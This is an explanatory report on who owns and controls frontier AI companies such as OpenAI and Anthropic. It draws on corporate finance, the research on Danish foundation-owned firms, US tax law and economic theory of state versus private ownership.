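# Why public ownership of AI companies is rare, and how nonprofit control of them works

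## What it means to own and to control an AI company

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and a handful of others, several of them Chinese. In most technology companies, the founders and investors who own the business also run it or choose who does. At OpenAI, however, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board but owns only about a quarter of the company, and at Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Governments regulate frontier AI developers and buy from them, but own very little of them.

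"Public ownership" can mean state ownership, in which a government or a body it controls holds shares in the company. It can also mean that the company is listed, so anyone can buy its shares on a stock exchange. Most owners of a listed company are private investors, and a state-owned company may have no shares for sale.

As of December 2026, state ownership of the leading AI developers is still nearly absent, and no government appears to control a leading Western one. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and points instead to small stakes under discussion. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer that has had public support.

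Listing on the stock market, by contrast, became common in 2026. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta had been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in mid-2026. Anthropic listed on 19 November and reported gross proceeds of $119.5 billion, including a private sale of non-voting shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) called Anthropic the first frontier AI lab to list, which is right only if one excludes companies whose AI work is part of a much larger business.

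OpenAI has not listed. It filed confidentially with the US securities regulator in June but had not decided when to list (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The company now plans to list in 2027. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, linked to the coming listing. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reported that Brockman told employees revenue would be the most important business metric, and that they should resist commercial pressures that get in the way of the mission. Whether a company can do both depends a good deal on who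 can overrule its managers.

### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a unit of ownership, and it usually carries two kinds of rights. Economic rights are a claim to dividends and to the value of the company. Control rights are the power to elect and remove directors and to approve or block major decisions. In the simplest company, every share has one vote and an equal claim to the profits, so someone with 10% of the shares has 10% of both. But a company can create several classes of shares with different mixes of economic and control rights, including a class with only one of the two.

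Shareholders control a company through its board of directors, which they elect. The directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day, and they approve the largest decisions, such as a merger or a sale of new shares. Shareholders do not give the chief executive orders, so an owner who dislikes what the company is doing has to persuade the directors or replace them. The power to replace directors is therefore the most important control right.

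Each director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so a director chosen by one big investor still may not favour that investor over the rest. In a nonprofit, the duty is to the organisation's purpose.

Anthropic's share structure largely separates economic rights from control. Amazon held 14.6% of the company at its listing and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026), and none of those shares has a vote. The seven co-founders together held about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September, according to the sum of the holdings listed in the Financial Express, which include some stock options. That is roughly an eighth of the company, less than Amazon has. But through a company they set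 up, the founders also hold one special share with no economic rights and 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, sets out these terms. The special share's votes do not apply to the directors whom the trust elects.

A more familiar way to separate ownership from control is the dual-class company, in which some shares carry more votes than others, usually so that founders keep control. SpaceX is an example. The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Musk owned about 42% of the company's equity and held 79% of the votes. A month later, Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1%, as does other coverage of the filing. Musk also has a second means of controlling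 the board. The Miami Herald reported that holders of SpaceX's Class B shares elect 51% of the directors in a separate vote, and that he owns 93.6% of that class.

### How new shares weaken old owners

Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to other people. Suppose an invented company, Fernhill, has 100 shares with one vote each. The nonprofit that started it holds 60 shares and the staff hold 40. To buy computers, Fernhill sells 50 new shares to investors at $10 million each. It now has 150 shares and an extra $500 million in cash. The nonprofit still has its 60 shares, but 60 out of 150 is 40%, so it no longer has a majority of the votes.

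The nonprofit has not lost any money, because its shares were worth $600 million both before and after the sale. Suppose Fernhill then does well and sells another 150 shares at $30 million each. The nonprofit's 60 shares are now worth $1.8 billion, three times as much as before, but they make up only 20% of the company, so the nonprofit has gone from outright control to one vote in five.

When a company issues new shares, an owner who buys none of them keeps its old percentage multiplied by the old number of shares and divided by the new number. This matters a great deal in AI because developers raise sums that few nonprofits could match. Eadicicco and Duffy report that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, and all of the money bought new shares, the new investors got about 14% of the company. The OpenAI Foundation's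 stake would then have fallen from the 26% it held in October 2025 to about 22%, unless it bought some of the new shares.

An owner facing dilution can keep buying shares, which takes money, or tie its control to something other than its percentage stake. The Foundation took the second approach. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, only the Foundation holds the special voting and governance rights that let it appoint every director of the operating company and replace any of them at any time. Dilution reduces its share of the profits but not this power.

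The Foundation also has some economic protection through a warrant, which is a right to receive or buy shares later if stated conditions are met. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets more shares, and the number increases with the price. This would dilute the other shareholders.

Ownership percentages therefore depend on which shares one counts. OpenAI gives Microsoft's holding in October 2025 as roughly 27% on a diluted basis, which also counts shares that people have a right to receive but that have not been issued. Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic seems to be a share of existing stock only. Lichtenberg values that holding at $161 billion at the listing price, which implies about $1.1 trillion for the whole company, whereas the usual $1.5 trillion valuation includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. Amazon also has notes that it can convert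 into stock under certain conditions, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

### Nonprofits, benefit corporations and state funds

A nonprofit is an organisation that may make a profit but must spend it on its purpose instead of distributing it to owners. A nonprofit hospital, for example, charges its patients and can end the year with a surplus, but it must put that surplus back into its work. A nonprofit can also own shares in an ordinary business. A business controlled by a nonprofit foundation is called a foundation-owned company.

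A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The American glasses retailer Warby Parker is a PBC with ordinary shareholders and a stock market listing. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also PBCs. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty to balance leaves directors a lot of discretion, and PBC status by itself does not change who elects them.

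A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for a country or region. Alaska's Permanent Fund invests the state's income from natural resources and pays residents a yearly dividend from the returns. Such funds normally buy small stakes and let others run the companies. Kalash wants any state holding in an AI company to work this way, in a separate fund with its votes capped or suspended, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at the same time has an obvious conflict of interest.

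Some of these funds have already invested in AI companies. GIC, which invests for Singapore's government, has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Its percentage stake is not public, because the prospectus individually names only investors with at least 5% and those selling shares in the offering. A state can therefore hold a small stake in any of these companies without appearing in a filing, though control would be much harder to hide.

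### Who owns the main developers

The table covers six developers. Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company behind the Qwen models, represents China. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, as shown on the cover of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Unlike a PBC, it has no public purpose for its directors to weigh.

| Developer | Legal form | Largest economic owners | Who elects the board | Known state holding |
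|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC, unlisted, under a nonprofit foundation | OpenAI, October 2025: Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, staff and other investors 47% (all before the March 2026 funding round) | The Foundation appoints and can replace every director | MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, invested in 2024; no control |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed since November 2026 | Lichtenberg, November 2026: Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, all without votes | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; founders have 50.1% of the vote on the rest | Asianet Newsable, November 2026: Singapore's GIC, over $4.5 billion invested; no control |
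| Alphabet (Google) | Ordinary corporation, listed | Large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock (2025) | Shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have more than half the votes (2025) | Small stakes of sovereign wealth funds such as Norway's; no control |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation, listed | Mark Zuckerberg, about 13% (2025) | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes (2025) | Small stakes of sovereign wealth funds such as Norway's; no control |
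| SpaceX | Ordinary corporation, listed since 2026 | The Next Web, April 2026: Musk about 42% | Miami Herald, 2026: Class B holders, chiefly Musk, elect 51% of directors | Gulf state funds invested in xAI before SpaceX absorbed it; no control |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands company, listed in New York and Hong Kong | Widely spread among investors, with no majority owner (2025) | Shareholders; a partnership of senior managers nominates a simple majority of directors | A state-backed fund took 1% of one subsidiary in January 2023; no majority stake in the parent |

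Hardly any of the largest economic owners in the table got their power over the board from the money they put in. Microsoft owns more of OpenAI than the Foundation does but appoints no directors. Musk and Zuckerberg are large owners, but their extra votes secure their control.

This raises the question of why states own so little of AI companies. Any government with money to invest could buy Alphabet shares, and several do, but none has bought a significant stake or taken control of a developer it considers strategically important. Another question is whether a nonprofit can direct a company that other people finance. The OpenAI Foundation has the formal power to replace the entire board at any time, but the company depends on investors who can decline to provide the tens of billions of dollars it needs, and on employees who can leave. Charitable foundations have owned large businesses for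 more than a century, so their record can help answer the second question.

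## Foundations that owned companies before AI

Nonprofits controlled large businesses long before OpenAI existed. The Danish brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it took control of his brewery in 1882. Economists call this kind of owner an industrial foundation. The company's founder usually gives it a controlling stake late in life, and the gift is irrevocable. Industrial foundations are most common in Denmark. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen 2018), a review of the international evidence, estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5% of Danish employment, half of Danish research spending and 70% of Danish stock market value.

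### How four companies came under nonprofits

The simplest way for a foundation to keep control of a company is to own all of it and rule out a sale. Ernst Abbe, a physicist and a partner in the German optics firm Carl Zeiss, set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889. It has owned all of Zeiss since 1891 and all of the glassmaker Schott since 1919, according to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024). Both businesses were legally part of the foundation until a 2004 reform made them separate companies, with the foundation as sole shareholder. Its statutes still prohibit it from selling its shares in either one, according to ZEISS's website, and the dividends pay for research and teaching. Nobody can outvote the foundation, but neither company can raise money by selling new shares to outside investors and remain wholly owned.

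Carlsberg has outside investors, and its foundation keeps control through share classes. On 31 December 2024 it held 29.63% of the capital and 77.25% of the votes, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Asset management & investments*. Each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share, so someone who owns all the A shares and no B shares has a majority of the votes if the A shares make up more than one-eleventh of the capital, or about 9%.

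The foundation's charter sets a higher floor. An amendment in 2007 loosened the requirement, but the foundation must still own more than 25% of the capital and hold at least 51% of the votes, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S*. A year later, Carlsberg issued new shares to help pay for its part of the takeover of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

Novo Nordisk, the maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs, was formed in 1989 by the merger of two Danish insulin companies, each backed by a foundation. The foundations merged too. The Novo Nordisk Foundation now owns all the A shares through a holding company, which gives it about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes (2025). It used that power in the autumn of 2025, when it wanted a more thorough overhaul of the company's board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors left as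 a result, and the foundation's chair became the company's chair.

In the United States, the chocolate maker Milton Hershey, who had no children, gave his stock in 1918 to a trust that supports a school for orphans. The trust has held a majority of the company's votes ever since. As of 2025, it owned little more than a quarter of the shares but had nearly four-fifths of the votes, because it holds a class of shares with ten votes each.

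### Why a founder would choose a nonprofit

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, published the standard explanation of nonprofits in 1980. It starts from the ban on distributing profit, which he calls the nondistribution constraint. Someone who pays for food to be sent to a famine abroad cannot see whether it arrives, so a profit-seeking business could deliver half of it and keep the difference. The managers of a nonprofit would have much less to gain from cheating, so the donor has some reason to trust them. Hansmann calls the underlying problem contract failure, because a buyer who cannot judge what was delivered cannot enforce a contract for it. But managers who cannot keep the profit also have less reason to hold down costs.

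*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 article in the Columbia Law Review, treats contract failure as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) criticizes it, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms and arguing that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating is the wrong test.

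Hansmann's 1996 book *The Ownership of Enterprise* extended the idea to ownership in general. Investors, workers, customers and suppliers all deal with a company, and any of these groups could own it. The owners have to watch the managers, agree among themselves and bear the risk, while the other groups have to protect themselves by contract, which can go wrong. Hansmann expects ownership to end up with the group whose ownership makes the total of these costs lowest. In big businesses that is usually the investors, who mostly want the same thing. A nonprofit has no owners, so no one profits from exploiting the customers, but no one with money at stake watches the managers either.

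This does not fit a brewery very well, since people can tell whether they like the beer. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, argue that the nonprofit form instead protects the founder, who wants the company to outlive him, usually under his name, but cannot check after his death that anyone is following his wishes. Giving control to people who cannot profit from selling the company makes them less likely to betray those wishes. An AI developer is closer to Hansmann's original case, because its customers can judge a model's answers but have little means of judging how carefully the company tested it for dangers.

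Standard theory implies that foundation-owned companies should do badly. Foundation directors usually choose their own successors, and shareholders cannot remove them. Denmark's regulator checks that foundations obey the law and their charters but does not intervene in business decisions. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that the directors have no stock options and are paid an average of a little over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed companies receive.

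### How foundation-owned companies perform

On average, though, foundation-owned companies do about as well as other companies. Most of the evidence is in Thomsen's review. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) adds a large study of survival and borrowing.

| Sample | Comparison group | Profitability | Growth, risk and borrowing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
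| Firms among Denmark's 300 largest outside finance, 1982–92 | Investor-owned and family-owned firms | No significant difference | Similar sales growth, steadier earnings, less debt | Thomsen |
| 171 firms on the Copenhagen stock exchange, 1996–99, 20 of them under foundations | The other listed firms | No significant difference, including in risk-adjusted stock returns | Not reported | Thomsen |
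| All Danish foundation-owned companies, 2000–12 | Other Danish companies | Lower overall; higher among large firms, lower among small ones | Sales grew 4.8% a year against 6.7%; lower risk | Thomsen |
| German foundation-owned firms, in a 2014 study | Firms of similar size in the same industry | Return on assets not significantly different; return on equity significantly lower | Less debt and less risk | Thomsen |
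| 394 Danish foundation-owned firms, 2003–12 | About 50,000 other firms | Not tested | Less debt, longer survival | Thomsen and colleagues |

Foundation-owned firms borrow much less than other firms and are much more likely to survive. After adjusting for size, industry and profitability, Thomsen and colleagues found that equity (the share of assets not financed by debt) was 11 percentage points higher in foundation-owned firms. The gap was 8 points against other large firms and 6 against family firms. They estimated that a company had a 30% chance of lasting beyond the age of 40 under a foundation and a 10% chance otherwise. The slower growth of foundation-owned firms probably has the same cause as their low debt. Foundations dislike borrowing for acquisitions and avoid issuing shares that would weaken their control.

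Investors may like foundation ownership a little less than these averages imply. In a study of 52 announcements by listed German firms, share prices rose when foundations reduced their stakes but did not fall significantly when foundations increased them. Hershey's controlling trust put the company up for sale in 2002 and then backed out. Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick (2008) studied the episode with a similar method and concluded that the trust's control was costing shareholders money. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey's shares beat both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the abandoned sale. Both could be right, since a company can outperform its rivals and still be worth more to a buyer.

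The comparisons also have a selection problem. A typical founder donates the business to a foundation perhaps 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed young never had the chance to count as foundation-owned. A survival curve that starts at birth therefore counts those 30 years in the foundations' favour. To address this, Thomsen and colleagues also look at companies that had already reached 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary ones had gone, against 30% of those under foundations. The gap is still wide, but founders who care enough about a company's future to set up a foundation may also have built sturdier companies, and starting the count later does not remove that effect.

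A second bias is that good companies leave the comparison group. Foreign buyers often acquire highly profitable Danish companies, which then drop off the Danish stock exchange and out of the data, whereas foundations generally refuse to sell. A shortage of capital can also make a company look better than it is. If it can fund only its five best projects, its average return will be higher than that of a rival that funds ten worthwhile ones, even though the rival earns more in total.

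Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that the companies' good start fully explains their record, because foundations had owned half the companies in their sample for more than five decades. The most direct test is a 2015 study by Johan Kuhn and Thomsen, which followed companies that switched to foundation ownership and compared them with similar companies that did not. The switch had no significant effect on performance. Foundation ownership probably has little effect on profits either way.

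### Managerial distance

In a 2013 paper, Hansmann and Thomsen try to explain why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. They focus mainly on managerial distance, which is roughly how far the foundation's board stands apart from the running of the company. At one extreme, the same people sit on both boards and meet in the same office, and the foundation hardly exists except on paper. At the other, the foundation has its own directors, staff and address, and outside investors hold some of the company's shares.

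They measure distance with six yes-or-no questions:

- Do no more than two people sit on both boards?
- Do private investors hold some of the shares?
- Does the company have shares on the stock exchange?
- Does the foundation own more than one company?
- Does it have a separate address?
- Does its charter include a general charitable purpose?

The highest possible score is five, because the second and third questions cannot both be answered yes. In the 2018 version, which renames the measure the Foundation Governance Index and covers 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, each extra point was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average was 5%. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, and the rest earned 3.8%. Returns were highest when one or two people sat on both boards, rather than none, presumably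 because a foundation with no one inside the company does not know enough about it.

Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors who also run a company judge their own work, while more distant directors see it roughly as an owner would. They also think distant directors identify more with the founder whose wishes they carry out. But a profitable company can more easily afford extra directors and a second office, so the cause may run the other way. They do show, however, that a foundation's score in 1998 predicted its company's later profits, while profits in 1998 predicted neither later profits nor a higher score. The effect disappears when they compare each company only with itself over time. That test is weak because governance seldom changed within five years, but it leaves the evidence dependent on comparisons between companies, which may differ in other ways too.

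Denmark's savings banks had a similar experience. A 1988 law let them become ordinary companies controlled by foundations, but required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board as well. Only 6 of the 17 that converted survived to 2009, and critics blamed some of the failures partly on poor oversight by the foundations. Parliament dropped the overlap requirement in 2011. The OpenAI Foundation's board largely overlaps with its company's board, which is the arrangement that did worse in Denmark.

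Separation does not help if the wrong people sit on the foundation's board. In Italy, local authorities choose most of the directors of the foundations that own banks, and local politicians dominate their boards. Thomsen reports that these banks have more bad loans and less capital than other banks.

### The American rule of 1969

Foundation-owned companies were fairly common in the United States until Congress passed the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Legislators believed that some donors were using foundations to hold on to their businesses, that foundation managers were neglecting charity for commerce, and that the companies had an unfair advantage over competitors whose owners paid tax. One of their examples was a foundation that controlled 26 corporations, including a big-city newspaper, several banks and three large hotels.

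The U.S. *Internal Revenue Code § 4943* taxes private foundations that own too much of a company. A private foundation is, roughly, a charity that gets its money from one or a few donors rather than the wider public. It may hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders hold. Insiders include large donors, their families and the foundation's managers. The limit rises to 35% if someone unconnected with the foundation has effective control of the company. A foundation above the limit owes a yearly tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and a further 200% if it still has not sold the excess by the end of a set period.

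Suppose a foundation holds 60% of a company worth $1 billion, with one vote per share, and the founder's family holds another 5%. The foundation may keep 15%, so its excess is 45%, worth $450 million. The first tax would be $45 million a year, and the second would be $900 million, more than the foundation's entire $600 million stake. In practice, no foundation lets the second tax apply. A foundation that receives the shares as a gift or bequest has five years to sell the excess, and can ask for five more if the gift is unusually large.

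An American who copied what Jacobsen did in Denmark would therefore have created a foundation that had to sell most of the company. Joel Fleishman, who reviewed the arguments for the rule in 2001, thought other tax provisions already dealt with the abuses Congress had in mind, and called the rule "a wrong-headed idea". The rule does not apply to Hershey's trust, apparently because the trust supports a school and so does not count as a private foundation. Hershey is the only American company Thomsen found that comes close to the Danish form, although many nonprofit hospital groups have a similar structure. Tax only partly explains why the form is rare outside northern Europe. Britain has no 20% limit, yet Thomsen could identify only two active cases there, Lloyd's Register and the Guardian Media Group, and he says the charity regulator there is at least as sceptical as the American authorities.

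Congress made an exception in 2018 after years of lobbying by the foundation that owns Newman's Own, the food company of the late actor Paul Newman, as Loeb & Loeb's *Newman's Own Foundation Pushes Through Exception to Private Foundation Excess Business Holding* (2018) recounts. The conditions are strict:

- The foundation must hold all the voting stock and must not have bought any of its stake.
- Within 120 days of the end of each year, the company must pay the foundation all its net operating income, apart from a reasonable reserve for the needs of the business.
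- No major donor or member of a donor's family may work for the company, and it may not lend them money.
- Most of the foundation's directors must be people who are not directors or officers of the company and do not belong to a major donor's family.

The law firm Adler & Colvin (2018) thought few family foundations could use the exception. The tax lawyers Fox and Headley concluded that its conditions might be insurmountable for foundations other than Newman's Own. The exception would not help an AI developer, because all the profit must go to the foundation, leaving none to pay outside investors. The OpenAI Foundation's power over its company is far above the 20% limit, and it can keep that power only as long as tax law does not class it as a private foundation.

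### Growing without outside money

Most foundation-owned companies could pay for much of their own growth. Brewers and lens makers are profitable, and a foundation that needs only modest dividends can leave the rest of the profit in the business. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits only companies with a solid equity base and enough cash flow to finance a large part of their own expansion. The average company in Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish sample had assets of about $500 million. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, more than 200 times as much.

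Shares with extra votes can, to some extent, let a foundation keep control while its company sells more shares to outsiders, as at Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. But Thomsen reports that institutional investors, such as pension funds, have refused for decades to buy new issues of low-vote shares, so foundation-owned companies stopped offering them. Investors in American technology companies have been more willing to buy such shares.

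At the growth rates in the table, sales over the 12 years would have risen by about 75% at foundation-owned companies and by almost 120% at other companies. A brewer can survive growing that much more slowly than its rivals, but an AI developer that did so might soon have no leading model for its nonprofit to control.

Most Danish foundations also want much the same thing as other shareholders. The Hempel Foundation, which controls a paint company, has a typical charter. Its first purpose is to keep the company going and help it develop on a sound business basis, and charity is funded from what is left. OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated purposes concern humanity as a whole, and could require the company to hold back a profitable product. The Danish record is good evidence that a nonprofit can own a competitive business for a century, but much weaker evidence that a nonprofit would make its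 company give up profit for its mission.

Some evidence suggests that foundation-owned companies behave differently from conventional ones. Thomsen reports that they pay employees well and dismiss them less often. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a 28-country study, which its author co-wrote, in which foundation-owned companies scored about 8 points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings. Neither finding involves a foundation that stopped its company from doing something lucrative.

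## Why states owned few technology firms before AI

Governments have owned many companies, but few that made computers or software. After the Second World War, most of Western Europe put its telephone networks, railways, airlines and power stations under state ownership, and some countries also took over steel and arms makers. From the 1980s, governments sold many of these companies to private owners, a policy known as privatisation. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001), a survey of research on privatisation, estimates that state-owned companies produced more than 10% of the world's output in 1979 and less than 6% two decades later.

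### What a contract leaves out

A government that wants a prison run or a missile built can employ people to do it or pay a private company. The choice matters because no contract can cover everything that might happen. When something comes up that the contract does not mention, whoever owns the prison or the factory decides what to do. Economists call this power residual control rights.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models the choice between public and private ownership. A manager runs a facility that either he or the government owns. He can put effort e into cutting costs, for example by hiring cheaper guards, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). He can also put effort i into improving quality, which adds β(i) after subtracting what the improvement costs to run. Both sides can see all this, but neither could prove it in court, so a contract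 cannot forbid, reward or punish it.

If the manager owns the facility, he can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving, while the government bears all the damage. An improvement in quality earns him nothing unless the government agrees to pay extra, so the two sides bargain and split the gain equally. He therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

If the government owns the facility, the manager needs its permission for either kind of change. The two sides bargain over the saving minus the damage, so he has a reason to care about the damage. But the government can replace him and still carry out part of his idea. Only a fraction of the gain, λ in the model, depends on his staying, and he gets half of that fraction, so he does too little of both kinds of change.

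In each case the manager adds effort until the last dollar of effort brings him exactly one dollar. In the table, ′ marks the gain from one more dollar of effort.

| Who owns the facility | Cost-cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Manager | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Government | (λ/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1 |

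Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending $1 million on either cutting costs or making improvements yields $4 million, and that spending four times as much only doubles the yield. A private owner then spends $4 million to save $8 million, and $1 million on improvements worth $4 million, for a net gain of $7 million before counting the damage from cost cutting. Suppose also that λ is one half. If each dollar saved does 10 cents of damage, society gains $6.2 million under private ownership and only $3.2 million under state ownership. If each dollar saved does 90 cents of damage, society loses $200,000 under private ownership but still gains $1.8 million under state ownership. Society does equally well under either when each dollar saved does about 63 cents of damage. If the public manager is irreplaceable, so that λ is 1, that figure falls to 33 cents.

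State ownership is therefore better when the harm from cost-cutting is nearly as large as the savings, and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have almost as much reason to make them as private ones. Private ownership is better when the harm is small. Competition also strengthens the case for private ownership, but only if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. In the model, costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower.

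Hart and colleagues think rubbish collection should be private, because a careless collector does little lasting harm. They also favour private weapons production, because the buyer can test whether a missile meets its specification and innovation matters a great deal. They would keep armed forces and nuclear weapons in state hands. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait until a private company broke its contract before acting, which might be too late.

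### Politicians and soft budgets

So far the model has assumed that the government wants what is good for the public. Andrei Shleifer's 1998 article *State versus Private Ownership* put more weight on politicians who want something else, such as jobs for their supporters or a factory kept open in a district they need to win. They could also pay a private company to do these things, but they would need to find the money and defend the subsidy in public. Shleifer concluded that even a government with good social aims "would rarely own producers to meet its objectives". Hart and colleagues show that corruption can also lead politicians to privatise too much, since the buyer of a prison can afford a bigger bribe than someone who hopes to be its warden.

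The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a different weakness, the soft budget constraint, in which continued losses do not force a company to close. Gérard Roland explains in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) that loss-making state companies in socialist economies never shut down, so they hardly responded to prices and their demand for materials led to general shortages.

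A state can end up putting more money into a failing project without anyone behaving foolishly. Suppose it has spent $100 million on a factory that turns out badly. Another $40 million would make the factory worth $60 million, and closing it would bring in nothing. Spending the extra money is now the sensible choice, even though the whole project will have cost $140 million. The manager can expect this from the start, so he has little reason to control costs. The state would do better if it could convince people in advance that it would refuse to spend more.

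Private lenders and investors can have the same problem. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2004) concluded in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint (The Ending)* that it can arise in any economic system, although Maskin thinks capitalist economies have been less vulnerable to it. A state can sometimes solve the problem without selling the company. Poland cut off easy credit in 1990 and convinced managers that it would not bail them out. Its state companies improved markedly over the next three years without being privatised, according to research by Pinto, Belka and Krajewski that Megginson and Netter review.

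### What happened when governments sold

Megginson and Netter reviewed 38 studies of companies before and after privatisation and concluded that the companies almost always became more efficient and more profitable, and invested more. Ahmed Galal and colleagues compared 12 large privatised firms, mostly airlines and utilities, with estimates of how they would have done if they had stayed state-owned. Society as a whole gained from privatisation in 11 of the 12 cases. La Porta and López-de-Silanes found that output at 218 privatised Mexican companies rose by 54% while employment fell by half. They attributed 64% of the rise in profits to better productivity, 31% to savings at the expense of workers who lost their jobs, and 5% to higher prices.

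These results have some weaknesses. Governments often sold their healthiest companies first, to make privatisation look good, and many sales coincided with other reforms. A privatised monopoly can also raise its profits by charging more. Newbery and Pollitt found that the restructuring and sale of Britain's electricity generators cut costs by 5% a year, but that producers and shareholders took more than the whole benefit, leaving consumers and the government worse off. Few of the studies looked at consumers. Hart and colleagues' model also predicts lower costs under private ownership. The dispute is over quality that a contract cannot specify, which the studies measured least.

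The evidence on partial state ownership is mixed. Boardman and Vining found that, among the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States in 1983, those with both state and private owners were no more profitable than fully state-owned ones. Their later study of Canada found that companies with both kinds of owner did better than state-owned ones but worse than private ones.

Kole and Mulherin studied 17 American companies in which the US government took over German and Japanese shareholdings during the Second World War. The government held between 35% and 100% of the stock, for as long as 23 years. They compared five of the companies with private competitors and found similar performance. The sample is small, but it suggests that a government can own shares without doing much harm if the company faces competition and the government does not try to run it.

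### TSMC, Airbus and Bull

State ownership can also help start a company that private investors will not fund. *Privatization and the Rational Ownership Structure* (Polterovich, 2012) argues that state companies can launch large modernising projects, especially in developing economies, and that their efficiency relative to private companies depends on the quality of a country's institutions. The best example in technology is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that supplies Nvidia and many others.

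Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, was running Taiwan's state industrial research institute in 1985 when he proposed the company that became TSMC, which would make only chips designed by other firms. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest, according to SemiWiki. In the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007), Chang recalled that the government provided 48% of the $220 million in starting capital, the Dutch electronics company Philips 27%, and a dozen Taiwanese investors the rest. Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang Built TSMC Into a Chipmaking Colossus* (2026) gives almost the same percentages, 48.3% and 27.6%, but puts the capital at $145 million. Some popular histories put the government's share at only 21%.

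Chang said the company's survival was "touch and go" for about four years. Then a wave of American chip designers without their own factories became customers, and the company listed in Taiwan in 1994 at a value of $4 billion. The state sold most of its stake over the years and held 6.37% at the end of 2024, according to the National Development Fund's *2024 Annual Report*. That stake was then worth about NT$1.8 trillion and made up most of the fund's assets. Over the fund's lifetime, the treasury had put in NT$30.9 billion and taken out NT$336.5 billion.

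Airbus was a more mixed success. The French and German governments backed it as a joint venture in 1970, through a French state company and a group of German manufacturers, because no European planemaker could match Boeing on its own. Governments lent it money to develop new aircraft, and it repaid the loans from sales if the aircraft sold. It overtook Boeing in yearly deliveries in 2003. The World Trade Organization later found that some of those loans were illegal subsidies, and also ruled against American support for Boeing. Dividing the work among the sponsoring countries also caused problems. The A380 airliner fell badly behind schedule in 2006, partly because the French and German plants had designed its wiring with incompatible versions of the same software.

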